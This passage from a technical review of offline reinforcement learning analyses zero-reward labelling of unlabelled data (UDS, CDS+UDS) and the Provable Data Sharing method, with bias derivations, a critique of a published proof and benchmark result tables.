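The same bias formula applies to any way of filling in rewards, with (1 − f)·r replaced by the error e, the true reward minus the reward used. Each state-action pair adds (d^{π_β} − d^π̂)·e to the sum. The term in brackets is negative when the learned policy takes an action more often than it appears in the data.

Zero labels never overestimate the reward, so e is never negative and these actions lower the bias. A reward model can overestimate, and training steers the policy toward the actions whose rewards it overestimates. Grip B, for example, has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a true one of 0.3. If half the recordings use B and the learned policy always does, B adds (0.5 − 1)·(0.3 − 0.9) = 0.3 per step to the bias. If all its labels were zero, it would add (0.5 − 1)·0.3 = −0.15.

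Yu and colleagues offer this as an intuition for their results, but it covers only part of the sum. The sum also includes the actions that the policy abandons, and for those an underestimate raises the bias. In the unequal belt example, every error is an underestimate, yet the bias is still 18 because the zeros lower the estimate for the left belt so much.

Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero amounts to an extreme form of pessimism about rewards. Hu and colleagues point out that their penalised reward falls to zero and their method becomes UDS when labels are scarce or the unlabelled data differ greatly from the labelled data.

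### Weighting the unlabelled data

Giving unlabelled transitions less weight reduces the bias. If each counts only w times as much as a labelled one, the effective labelled share becomes n_L/(n_L + w·n_U), where n_U is the number of unlabelled recordings. If the unequal log has 1,000 recordings at each belt, with 50 scores at the left and 200 at the right, setting w = 0.02 raises the learned rewards to 0.58 at the left and 0.46 at the right, so the left belt's is again higher. However, the left belt now has the equivalent of 69 recordings instead of 1,000, which raises the sampling error.

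Yu and colleagues work out which distribution of pooled data is best. To minimise the reward bias alone, the share of each state-action pair should be proportional to

√( d_L(s, a) · d^π(s, a) )

where d_L is its share of the labelled data. A movement that makes up 16% of the labelled data and 4% of the policy's steps gets a weight proportional to 0.08, and a movement with no labels gets none. Taking the sampling error into account as well also favours putting more data where the learned policy goes. Both results therefore recommend reducing the distribution shift between the data and the policy.

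These shares are hard to estimate from a fixed log, so the practical method, CDS+UDS, uses the weights from CDS. In most of the experiments, an unlabelled transition gets a weight of one half if its conservative value equals the median for the labelled data. These weights only approximate the optimal ones. They also depend on values learned from the zero labels, so an undervalued transition may get too little weight.

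### Results on single tasks

The most detailed test uses a simulated one-legged hopper, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. Each set comes from a random, medium or expert policy. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, and the last column gives the result when every transition has its true reward.

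| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled data only | UDS | CDS+UDS | All data, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
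| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

UDS made the score worse in two rows, for different reasons. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the loss came from adding weaker behaviour to the training data. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while zeros cut it to 9.9, so the zero labels caused the loss. Zero labels can therefore hurt even when the unlabelled data are poor. Yu and colleagues explain that medium data already cover the states fairly well, so the random data add little coverage to offset the bias from the zero labels.

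The largest gains came from adding unlabelled expert recordings, for which a reward of zero is most inaccurate. Even when the only labelled data was random, the score rose from 9.6 to 95.9. Much of this improvement probably comes from copying the expert, but the hopper comparison doesn't include a plain imitation method, so it can't show how much.

The amount of unlabelled data also matters. With random labelled data and 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, UDS scored 10.0, against 71.9 with true rewards. UDS reached 81.8 with 100,000 transitions and 97.0 with a million. If half of each batch was labelled at every size, the mixture of labels did not change, which supports the view that more unlabelled data helps by reducing sampling error.

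On the hopper, UDS did better than a reward model fitted to the same labels, but part of its lead depended on having very few labels. With medium unlabelled data and 10,000 expert labels, UDS scored 64.4 and the reward model 51.7. With 20,000 expert labels, they scored 99.2 and 96.7, a gap smaller than the reported error margins. When the 20,000 labels came from a random policy instead, UDS still led by 59.9 to 47.5.

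In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the labelled data were ten expert demonstrations, and the unlabelled data were a million transitions from the robot moving towards other places. In the medium maze, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for the demonstrations alone and 0.0 for the reward model. In the large maze, UDS scored 33.1 and CDS+UDS scored 47.1, compared with 0.7 for the demonstrations alone. The robot earns a reward only at its goal, so most of the zeros were probably correct. The results are therefore stronger evidence that extra coverage helps than that UDS tolerates wrong labels.

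### Results on several tasks

The true reward of the borrowed data is known for the door and drawer tasks from the CDS experiments, so the zero labels can be checked against it. The first column gives the share of data from other tasks that already succeeds at the target task and is therefore wrongly labelled zero. The other columns give the success rates of the learned policies.

| Task | Borrowed data that succeed | Own data | UDS | CDS+UDS | Reward model |
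|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4% | 14.5% | 51.9% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Close door | 99.2% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 54.0% | 99.3% |
| Open drawer | 0.1% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 73.5% | 13.3% |
| Close drawer | 91.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 50.3% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% | 56.4% | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Yu and colleagues stress that UDS does well even though about 60% of the borrowed data have the wrong label, but the tasks differ greatly. For opening the drawer, nearly all the zeros are right, and for closing the drawer, the task's own data are already enough. The door starts closed in the other tasks, so almost every zero is wrong for closing the door. UDS fails at that task, while the reward model almost always succeeds. Opening the door is the best evidence that UDS tolerates wrong labels, since about half the labels are wrong and the success rate still more than triples.

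However, that result is unstable. In a separate test with three training runs and the same amount of medium-quality door data, UDS never opened the door, while training on the door data alone succeeded 14.8% of the time and CDS+UDS 30.0%. With only 2,000 labelled transitions from an expert, UDS reached 58.8%, compared with 31.3% for the labelled data alone. This fits the hopper results, where UDS did worst relative to using only the labelled data when that data already had fairly broad coverage.

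Another test used borrowed data filtered so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded at the target task. UDS averaged 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4% respectively. It did worst in the 5% case, where nearly all its labels were correct, and scored below the 33.4% achieved with only each task's own data. The content of the borrowed recordings can therefore matter more than whether their labels are correct.

In the camera-based experiment with ten tasks, UDS averaged 67.3% success, compared with 60.8% for training on each task's own data. All seven lifting tasks improved and all three placing tasks got slightly worse. The placing data came from policies that had reached about 80% success, twice the level for lifting, so placing had less to gain. CDS+UDS improved all ten tasks and averaged 75.0%, almost the same as CDS with true rewards. Yu and colleagues did not test a reward model in this experiment.

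On the walker, where rewards vary continuously, UDS gave unlabelled data the lowest reward in each task's own data instead of zero. It averaged 797, below the 927 from separate training but close to the 781 from sharing all data with true rewards. CDS+UDS averaged 1,029, about the same as CDS with true rewards. Most of the harm again came from sharing unsuitable recordings, and the weights in CDS+UDS removed that harm.

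### Whether a constant label error matters

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, still describe zero labels as surprisingly effective despite their bias. Hu and colleagues object that the bias doesn't go away as the dataset grows. For N₀ labelled and N₁ unlabelled transitions, they show that

mean label error over all data = N₁/(N₀ + N₁) · (mean true reward of the unlabelled data)

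for rewards that are never negative. If the parcel robot's unscored movements are worth 0.6 on average, the mean error is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Collecting ten times as many scored and unscored movements leaves it at 0.594. On this basis they say that UDS "suffers from a constant reward bias", and they count it as an advantage of Provable Data Sharing that its reward error shrinks as labels accumulate.

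The lemma is correct, but it measures the error in the labels, not the loss in policy value. In the example with two belts, when 10% of the recordings are labelled at each belt, the mean label error is 0.585 and the algorithm chooses the best policy. When 5% are labelled at the left belt and 20% at the right, the error is slightly smaller, 0.58, but the chosen policy is worth 50 instead of 80. The loss depends on how the errors differ between policies, which the average over the data doesn't measure. The lemma alone therefore doesn't refute any of the three favourable cases.

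It does describe a weakness when the labelled shares are unequal. At the two belts, collecting more data with the same shares would never correct the choice, because the learned rewards would settle at 0.04 and 0.10. A reward model fitted only to the scores would approach the true rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 as scores accumulated at both belts.

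## The 2023 guarantee for learned rewards with an uncertainty penalty

The Provable Data Sharing (PDS) method of Hu and colleagues guards against overestimated rewards by lowering each predicted reward, and lowers it more when the scores give less information about similar movements. It then trains on all the data with the lowered rewards. For linear MDPs, Hu and colleagues state a bound on the suboptimality of the learned policy. The bound has a term from the dynamics, which shrinks with more unlabelled data, and a term from the reward, which does not. Their proof contains an error, but a simpler version of the method satisfies the same bound.

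### Fitting the reward and measuring its uncertainty

PDS estimates θ, the unknown vector that fixes the rewards in a linear MDP, from the N₀ labelled transitions by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ₀⁻¹ Σ φ r,  with Λ₀ = νI + Σ φφᵀ

Both sums run over the labelled transitions only, and ν is a small constant (1 in the theorem). Λ₀ has the same form as the matrix Λ in pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) but leaves out the unlabelled data.

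The true θ probably lies close to θ̂, but how close depends on the direction. If nearly all the scored movements have similar features, they fix the reward of such movements and reveal little about any others. A theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2011 makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the set

{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ₀ (θ − θ̂) ≤ α² }

where

α = √ν + r_max · √( 2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + N₀/(νd)) )

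This set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in the directions that the scores cover well and wide in the others. For any θ inside it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the reward of a movement with features φ differs from φᵀθ̂ by at most

u(s, a) = α√(φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ)

PDS subtracts this amount and cuts the result off at zero, the lowest possible reward:

r̃(s, a) = max( φᵀθ̂ − u(s, a), 0 )

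Take the two grips again, each with its own feature. With ν = 1 and δ = 0.05, α is about 5.3.

| Grip | Scores | Average score | Ridge estimate | Penalty u | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.06 | 0 |

Ridge regression lowers B's estimate to 0.60, because ν acts like one extra trial with a reward of zero. The penalty removes the rest of the overestimate, and both penalised rewards are now below the true ones, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The 5,000 unscored recordings of B don't enter Λ₀, so they can't shrink its reward penalty. With plain reward prediction they did shrink it, and B ranked above A, 0.89 to 0.57.

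### From penalised rewards to a policy

The remaining steps use standard tools.

1. Compute r̃(s, a) for every recorded transition, scored or not, and use it as the reward.
2. Run PEVI on all N₀ + N₁ transitions, where N₁ is the number of unlabelled ones. Its own penalty is Γ(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and Λ sums over all the data.

The first step overwrites even the real scores, but θ̂ already contains their information. Grip B now has a reward penalty that depends on 2 scores and a separate dynamics penalty that depends on 5,002 recordings.

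Because of the square root and the cut-off, r̃ is not linear in φ, so the regression inside PEVI can't reproduce it exactly. The simplest remedy is to have PEVI fit only the value of the next state and then add r̃, which the learner can compute for any state and action.

Hu and colleagues state their theorem for a different version of PDS. It searches the ellipsoid for the single vector θ̃ that gives PEVI the lowest estimated value, and labels all the data with φᵀθ̃. This search takes a lot of computation because each candidate θ requires a full run of PEVI, so they propose r̃ as an easily computed substitute. This substitute is pointwise, meaning that it takes the worst case for each movement separately instead of using one θ for all of them. For neural networks, they replace u with the disagreement among several reward models.

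### The bound and its two terms

Let C₀ and C₁ be the coverage numbers C† (higher is better) of the labelled and unlabelled data, both of which must be positive. The theorem sets ν = 1, α = 2r_max√(dζ₂) and β = c·d·r_max√ζ₁/(1 − γ), where c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, from every starting state,

suboptimality ≤ (2c·r_max/(1 − γ)²) · √( d³ζ₁ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + (4r_max/(1 − γ)) · √( d²ζ₂ / (N₀C₀) )

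The logarithmic terms are ζ₁ = log(4d(N₀ + N₁)/((1 − γ)δ)) and ζ₂ = log(2dN₀/δ).

The dynamics term is PEVI's usual bound, with the unlabelled data added to the count. In this term, 10,000 unlabelled transitions with a coverage of 0.1 count as much as 1,000 with a coverage of 1. The reward term depends only on the labelled data. Having four times as many scores of the same quality halves this term, up to the logarithmic factor.

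The dynamics term also grows faster with the length of the task. An error in the reward changes the value by at most its own size at each step, and the discount weights on the steps sum to 1/(1 − γ). An error in the dynamics can make the value of everything that follows wrong by up to r_max/(1 − γ), and these errors also add up over the steps.

The dynamics term has an extra factor of √d because PEVI estimates the value of the next state from the same data it uses in the regression. The proof therefore has to control the error for a family of possible value functions at once. Jin and colleagues note that splitting the data into separate samples can reduce this factor. They also show that PEVI's bound grows with d instead of d^{3/2} if the optimal policy's features span only a fixed number of directions.

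The sum N₀C₀ + N₁C₁ can understate the benefit of pooling the two datasets. Suppose the optimal policy divides its time equally between movements with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the labelled log has 100 of the first type and 4 of the second. The rarer type limits coverage, so N₀C₀ = 4/0.5 = 8. Now add 1,000 unlabelled movements, all of the second type. Because these include none of the first type, C₁ = 0 and the sum stays at 8. But the pooled log has 100 movements of the first type and 1,004 of the second, so its product of size and coverage is 100/0.5 = 200. The proof also works with this pooled figure, so the dynamics term shrinks. The reward term still depends on the labelled figure of 8, because only four movements of the second type have scores.

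### What remains when unlabelled data are endless

Suppose the unlabelled recordings are endless and show every movement in every situation. The learner can then work out exactly what any policy would do. Let ψ_π be the average feature vector over the steps of policy π, with later steps discounted. The value of the policy is

V^π = ψ_πᵀθ / (1 − γ)

The learner can compute ψ_π for every policy, and only θ is unknown. Its problem is a linear bandit with a single choice from a known set of vectors, where the payoff is linear in θ. Each option is a whole policy, and the payoffs lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Hu and colleagues identify the reward term of their bound with the bound for this bandit.

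For example, suppose that one policy for the parcel robot spends 70% of its time carrying and 30% placing, and another spends 40% and 60%. If carrying earns 0.2 per step and placing earns 0.9, the two policies are worth 41 and 62 with γ = 0.99. Now suppose the learner has only a handful of scores and estimates the rewards as 0.4 and 0.3. Its estimates of the policies' values become 37 and 34, so it picks the worse policy. More recordings of where the parcels go can't correct this error, since the learner already has the right percentages.

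### Why the bound holds

The proof is short for the pointwise reward r̃. Assume that the ellipsoid contains the true θ and that PEVI's estimate of the next state's value is never off by more than Γ. Each condition fails with probability at most δ. The first one gives, for every state and action,

r̃ ≤ r ≤ r̃ + 2u

The lower half holds because the true reward is at least φᵀθ̂ − u and at least zero. The upper half holds because the true reward is at most φᵀθ̂ + u.

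Write V_r^π for the value of policy π under the true reward and V_r̃^π for its value under the penalised one. Let π̂ be the learned policy and V̂ the pessimistic value that PEVI computes for it. Then

V̂ ≤ V_r̃^π̂ ≤ V_r^π̂

The first inequality holds because Γ is large enough to cover the error in the dynamics, so PEVI never overestimates its own policy for the reward it receives. The second holds because r̃ never exceeds r, wherever the policy goes. The true value of π̂ is therefore at least V̂, and the suboptimality satisfies

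V_r^π⋆ − V_r^π̂ ≤ ( V_r^π⋆ − V_r̃^π⋆ ) + ( V_r̃^π⋆ − V̂ )

In the first bracket the policy stays the same and only its rewards change, by at most 2u per step. The second bracket is PEVI's ordinary error when r̃ is the reward, at most 2Γ per step. This gives

suboptimality ≤ 2·E_π⋆[ Σ γᵗ u(sₜ, aₜ) ] + 2·E_π⋆[ Σ γᵗ Γ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Both sums follow the path of the optimal policy. To bring in the coverage numbers, the proof uses

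E_π⋆[ Σ γᵗ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ] ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · √( d/(N·C†) )

Applying this to Λ₀ with N₀C₀ and to Λ with N₀C₀ + N₁C₁, then substituting α and β, gives the two terms of the theorem. Keeping r̃ outside the regression slightly enlarges the family of value functions that β has to cover, which can raise the constant c but doesn't change the form of the bound.

The same argument shows what the reward penalty achieves. If PEVI used the plain prediction φᵀθ̂, the reward part of the bound would be

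E_π⋆[ Σ γᵗ u ] + E_π̂[ Σ γᵗ u ]

The second sum follows the learned policy, so it is small only if the scores also cover what that policy does, which nobody knows in advance. With the two grips, the learned policy might choose B, where u is 3.06, while the optimal policy chooses A, where u is 0.17. Subtracting u replaces the sum along the learned policy's path with a second copy of the sum along the optimal policy's path. Plain prediction can also have a guarantee, but only if the labels cover every policy the algorithm might choose.

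Jin and colleagues show the same effect in a general formula. They define the model error at a step as the correct target for the value estimate minus the estimate. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, the loss is at most the total error along the optimal path minus the total error along the learned path. Overestimates have a negative error, so those on the learned path raise this bound. When penalties rule out overestimates, errors on the learned path can only lower it.

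### The gap in the published proof

The proof that Hu and colleagues give is for the version that labels all the data with the single vector θ̃. Write V̂_θ for PEVI's pessimistic value when the reward is φᵀθ, π̂_θ for the policy it then learns, and θ⋆ for the true parameter. PDS returns the policy π̂_θ̃. The first step of the proof assumes that the value PEVI would compute with the true reward is no higher than the true value of this policy:

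V̂_θ⋆ ≤ V_r^π̂, with π̂ = π̂_θ̃

The proof cites a lemma for this, but the lemma compares a value and a policy that come from the same θ. Here the value comes from θ⋆ and the policy from θ̃, so the lemma doesn't apply.

The inequality itself is false in general. With unlimited unlabelled data, V̂_θ⋆ equals the optimal value, so the inequality would imply that the learned policy is optimal no matter how few scores there are.

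The two grips give a counterexample. With known dynamics and a single decision, V̂_θ is the larger of the two rewards under θ, and the search minimises it over the ellipsoid. Grip A's reward is at least about 0.43 for every θ in the ellipsoid, and the minimising θ gives both grips that reward. Because the grips are tied, PEVI may choose B, which earns 0.3. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 and the right side is 0.3.

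The theorem can also fail for this version. Suppose each score for B is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Both of B's scores are then 1 in 9% of logs, and in those logs the tie remains however many scores A receives. The bound shrinks to zero as A's scores and the unlabelled data accumulate, so if ties go to B, it eventually fails in those 9% of logs. With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows it to fail in at most 2%.

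The pointwise version gives A a reward of 0.43 and B a reward of 0, so it chooses A. It can lower B's reward to 0 without raising A's because no single θ has to fit both. The pointwise version, which Hu and colleagues introduce to save computation, is therefore also the one with a valid proof. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) also uses a pointwise penalty, and its bound has the same two parts.

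### How much unlabelled data improve the bound

To measure the benefit of unlabelled data, Hu and colleagues divide the bound for PDS by the bound for PEVI on the labelled data alone. Ignoring logarithms, the ratio is

√( N₀C₀ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + 2(1 − γ)/(c√d)

A ratio below 1 means the unlabelled data improve the bound. If N₀C₀ = 500 and N₁C₁ = 5,000, the first term is √(500/5,500), or about 0.30. The second, asymptotic term remains even with unlimited unlabelled data. It compares the reward term of PDS with the whole bound for the labelled data alone.

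The asymptotic term matters most in short tasks with few features. The table shows the full ratio for N₀C₀ = 500, with c set to 1 for illustration.

| N₁C₁ | Long task (γ = 0.99, d = 10) | Short task (γ = 0.5, d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Endless | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In the long task, nearly all of the bound comes from uncertainty about the dynamics, so unlabelled data can remove nearly all of it. In the short task, half of the bound remains however much unlabelled data is added. The ratio starts above 1 because the PDS bound includes a separate reward penalty even when there is no extra data to offset it. PDS has the better bound in the short task only when N₁C₁ is above 1,500, three times the labelled figure.

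These figures depend heavily on c. One step of the proof requires 36 + 8 log(64c²) ≤ c²/4, which holds only when c is at least about 22. At that value, the asymptotic term falls to 0.02 in the short task and 0.0003 in the long one. This makes unlabelled data look even more valuable, but only because a large c inflates the bound for using labelled data alone.

Hu and colleagues note that the asymptotic term also depends on the backbone, the offline algorithm that runs once the data have rewards. Some model-based algorithms have bounds that grow with d instead of d^{3/2}, and with such a backbone the asymptotic term no longer depends on the number of features. Hu and colleagues also cite a lower bound for offline learning in linear MDPs that grows like 1/(1 − γ)^{1.5}. With the best possible backbone, the asymptotic term would therefore shrink only like √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is a factor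 of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for PEVI. Missing rewards therefore matter more when the backbone already does better with labelled data alone.

The ratio compares two upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss may behave differently. For the parcel robot with d = 10, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, 500 scores give a reward term of about 625 even with a coverage of 1. No policy can lose more than 100, so this guarantees nothing. The reward term falls below 100 at about 26,000 scores, and the dynamics term, with c = 22, at about 750 billion recordings. Cutting such a bound to 30% doesn't guarantee a better robot. As with PEVI's bound, the rates are the useful part, because an engineer can use them to decide whether to spend the next day recording or scoring. When N₁C₁ is already large, the reward term can only fall if someone scores more movements or chooses better ones to score.

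### Whether the analysis could be tighter

To argue that their bound is tight, Hu and colleagues describe a problem and an unlucky dataset for which each inequality in the proof becomes an equality. The problem has one state and more than d actions, of which d are equally good. The features of the good actions point in d different directions, and the optimal policy picks one of these actions at random. In the dataset, the good actions have the lowest recorded rewards that their confidence ranges allow, and the other actions have the highest.

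Suppose a learner chooses between two actions. The best action is worth 0.6, but its recorded average is 0.5 and its penalty is 0.1, so its penalised score is 0.4. The other action is worth 0.4, but its recorded average is 0.6 and its penalty is 0.2, so its penalised score is also 0.4. If the learner picks the other action, it loses 0.2, which is twice the penalty on the best action.

The construction gives the features a length of √d, but the theorem assumes a length of at most 1. Using features of length 1 fixes this. The coverage step is then no longer an exact equality, but it loses only about 1% for d = 10 and N·C† = 500.

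A more important limit is that the dataset is hand-picked. Data are very unlikely to sit at the edge of the confidence range in every direction at once, so typical losses should be smaller. The example also covers only this algorithm and these confidence ranges, so another method might do better. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm, but it assumes fully labelled data and leaves a gap of size β. Because the example has only one state, the next state is always known, so the example can't show whether the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the dynamics term is necessary.

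### What the guarantee assumes

Lai and colleagues call the linear MDP assumption inflexible and say that real problems rarely satisfy it. A missing feature is especially harmful because the penalty doesn't account for it. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 less for handling a fragile parcel this way, but no feature records fragility. As scores accumulate, u shrinks towards zero, but the predictions for fragile parcels stay too high.

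The scores must also be right on average for the movements they describe. The person may use earlier scores to decide which movement to score next, but the decision must not depend on how that movement turned out. If they watch the recordings and score only the successes, the regression is fitted to a biased sample and the ellipsoid may not contain the true θ.

All the recordings, labelled or not, must come from the same dynamics, as they must for CDS and UTDS. The proof also assumes that the discounted version of PEVI, which repeats its update until the values stop changing, will converge. Repeated linear regression of this kind doesn't always converge. The version with a fixed number of steps avoids the problem because it works backwards through the episode once.

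Finally, the labelled data must cover the optimal policy. If that policy sometimes uses a suction cup and none of the 500 scored movements involves one, C₀ is zero and the reward term is infinite. A million unscored recordings of the suction cup wouldn't help. The penalised reward for these movements would probably be zero, so the learned policy would avoid them unless they led to rewards elsewhere. The pointwise proof still gives a weaker guarantee, because it works for any comparison policy in place of π⋆. The learned policy is nearly as good as the best policy that uses only well-scored movements and well-recorded dynamics.

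## Reward ensembles in Provable Data Sharing and what its experiments show

The ellipsoid that PDS uses in linear MDPs requires a known feature vector φ for every state and action. A robot with a camera has no such vector. Its reward model is usually a neural network, and no simple formula gives the network's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues therefore train several networks on the same scores and lower the predicted reward where the networks disagree. All their experiments use this version of PDS.

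### Disagreement as a penalty

Each of L networks learns to predict the recorded rewards. As in UTDS, different random starting weights are the usual way to make the networks disagree. These were enough to produce a varied set of reward functions for Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, who fitted their networks to human comparisons. Write μ(s, a) for the average of the L predictions and σ(s, a) for their standard deviation. The penalised reward is

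r̃(s, a) = max( μ(s, a) − kσ(s, a), 0 )

Here σ replaces √(φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ) from the linear version, and k replaces α as the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five networks predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 for a fast swing of the robot arm. These predictions have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.26. For a slow lift, the networks predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.014.

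| k | Fast swing | Slow lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

The slow lift ranks above the fast swing once k exceeds about 0.41. With k = 0, the method is plain reward prediction. With a very large k, every unlabelled transition on which the networks disagree at all gets a reward of zero, as in UDS.

The linear version overwrites the real scores too, but the practical algorithm relabels only the unlabelled transitions. The same movement can therefore have a reward of 0.6 where a person scored it and 0.3 where nobody did. Its average reward again depends on how much of its data is labelled, as it did at the two belts, although the effect is smaller than when unlabelled transitions get a reward of zero.

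Once all the data have rewards, Hu and colleagues run implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that estimates values only for recorded actions. It then trains the policy to imitate those actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the action's estimated value and V is an estimate of what good recorded actions achieve in that state. With β = 3, an action whose Q is 1 above V gets about 20 times the weight of an action whose Q equals V.

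### Taking the minimum and setting k automatically

A simpler kind of pessimism uses the lowest of the L predictions. If the predictions behave like draws from a normal distribution, their minimum is on average about

μ − Φ⁻¹( (L − π/8) / (L − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14, not a policy. For L = 10 this is 1.56 standard deviations below the mean, so taking the minimum is roughly the same as setting k = 1.56. The figure is 1.19 for 5 networks and 2.51 for 100. Adding networks therefore strengthens the penalty even if their disagreement stays the same.

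The best k varies between tasks, and an offline learner can't try several values on the real robot. Hu and colleagues combine the minimum with a further penalty that adjusts itself:

r̃(s, a) = max( minⱼ fⱼ(s, a) − kσ(s, a), 0 ),  with k = a · max(μ_L − μ_U, 0) / (|μ_L| + ε)

Here fⱼ is the prediction of network j, μ_L and μ_U are the mean predicted rewards of the labelled and unlabelled data, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every experiment uses a = 25 and L = 10. If the labelled movements average 0.60 and the unlabelled ones 0.54, k is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the whole penalty is about 4.1 standard deviations. If the unlabelled movements average 0.30, k rises to 12.5. If they average 0.60 or more, k is zero, but the minimum still keeps the reward below the mean.

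The rule reflects an observation by Hu and colleagues that tasks need more pessimism when the unlabelled data are worse than the labelled data. This is plausible because low labels do little harm to poor recordings. But the rule relies on predicted rewards for the unlabelled data, and these may be wrong. In the two-grip example, the scored movements average 0.60, and the model predicts 0.9 for the 5,000 unscored recordings of grip B, whose true reward is 0.3. The rule then sets k to zero, the weakest penalty available, because of the overestimate that the penalty should correct. The value of k also depends on the scale of the rewards, and adding 1 to every reward in the earlier example would reduce it from 2.5 to 0.94.

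### What the ensemble does not guarantee

The proof for the pointwise version of PDS requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error in the predicted reward for every state and action. The ellipsoid penalty meets this condition with high probability. Hu and colleagues don't prove the same for kσ, so their theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they test.

The two measures can differ widely, as linear regression shows. Ridge regression has exactly one solution, so ten linear models fitted to the same scores are identical and σ is zero everywhere, even for grip B, where the ellipsoid gives a penalty of 3.06 because there are only two scores. Neural networks give different predictions because they start from different weights and training takes them to different solutions. These differences often grow where scores are scarce, but they are not guaranteed to. Fitting each model to a different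 random sample of the scores would make even linear models differ, but an error shared by all the models would still not show up in σ.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in their backbone algorithm. The theorem relies on pessimistic value iteration, which has its own penalty to cover errors in the dynamics, but the experiments use IQL, which has no such penalty.

### Results on the hopper and the walker

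The single-task tests use the one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded data. Each test has 50,000 labelled transitions. Hu and colleagues also describe these as 50 trajectories. That would require every episode to last the full 1,000 steps, but random hopper episodes in D4RL last about 22. The scores below are averages over five training runs, and an expert again scores about 100.

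| Robot | Labelled / unlabelled data | UDS | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium / medium, 100,000 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Medium / medium, 400,000 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
| Hopper | Medium / medium, 600,000 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Hopper | Expert / random, 100,000 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random / expert, 100,000 | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
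| Walker | Medium / medium, 100,000 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker | Medium / medium, 400,000 | 75.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Walker | Medium / medium, 600,000 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Walker | Expert / random, 100,000 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random / expert, 100,000 | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS beat both UDS and plain prediction in eight of the ten tests. UDS won by more than 10 points on the hopper with random unlabelled data, and plain prediction led by 0.8 points in one walker test. PDS also avoided the worst failures of the other two methods. Plain prediction did well with expert unlabelled data and badly with random data, while UDS did the opposite.

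With expert unlabelled data, UDS does much worse here than in Yu and colleagues' hopper test. It scored 81.8 in their test with 10,000 labelled random transitions, but only 4.3 here with 50,000 and the same amount of unlabelled expert data. The larger labelled set may explain part of the drop, since under UDS only the random transitions have positive rewards.

Increasing the unlabelled data from 100,000 to 600,000 transitions raised PDS's score by only 2 points on the hopper and 3 on the walker. With equal coverage, the dynamics term of the theoretical bound would have fallen by about half. Perhaps the extra medium recordings contained little that wasn't already in the first 100,000 transitions.

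### Results with data from other tasks

Hu and colleagues also repeated the door and drawer experiment using the same set-up as the CDS tests, but with IQL as the backbone algorithm.

| Task | Own data | UDS | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 4.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Close door | 0.0 | 0.0 | 110.8 | 114.3 | 113.2 |
| Open drawer | 29.6 | 30.4 | 102.6 | 153.8 | 135.6 |
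| Close drawer | 175.0 | 182.2 | 182.2 | 182.8 | 182.6 |
| Average | 52.4 | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |

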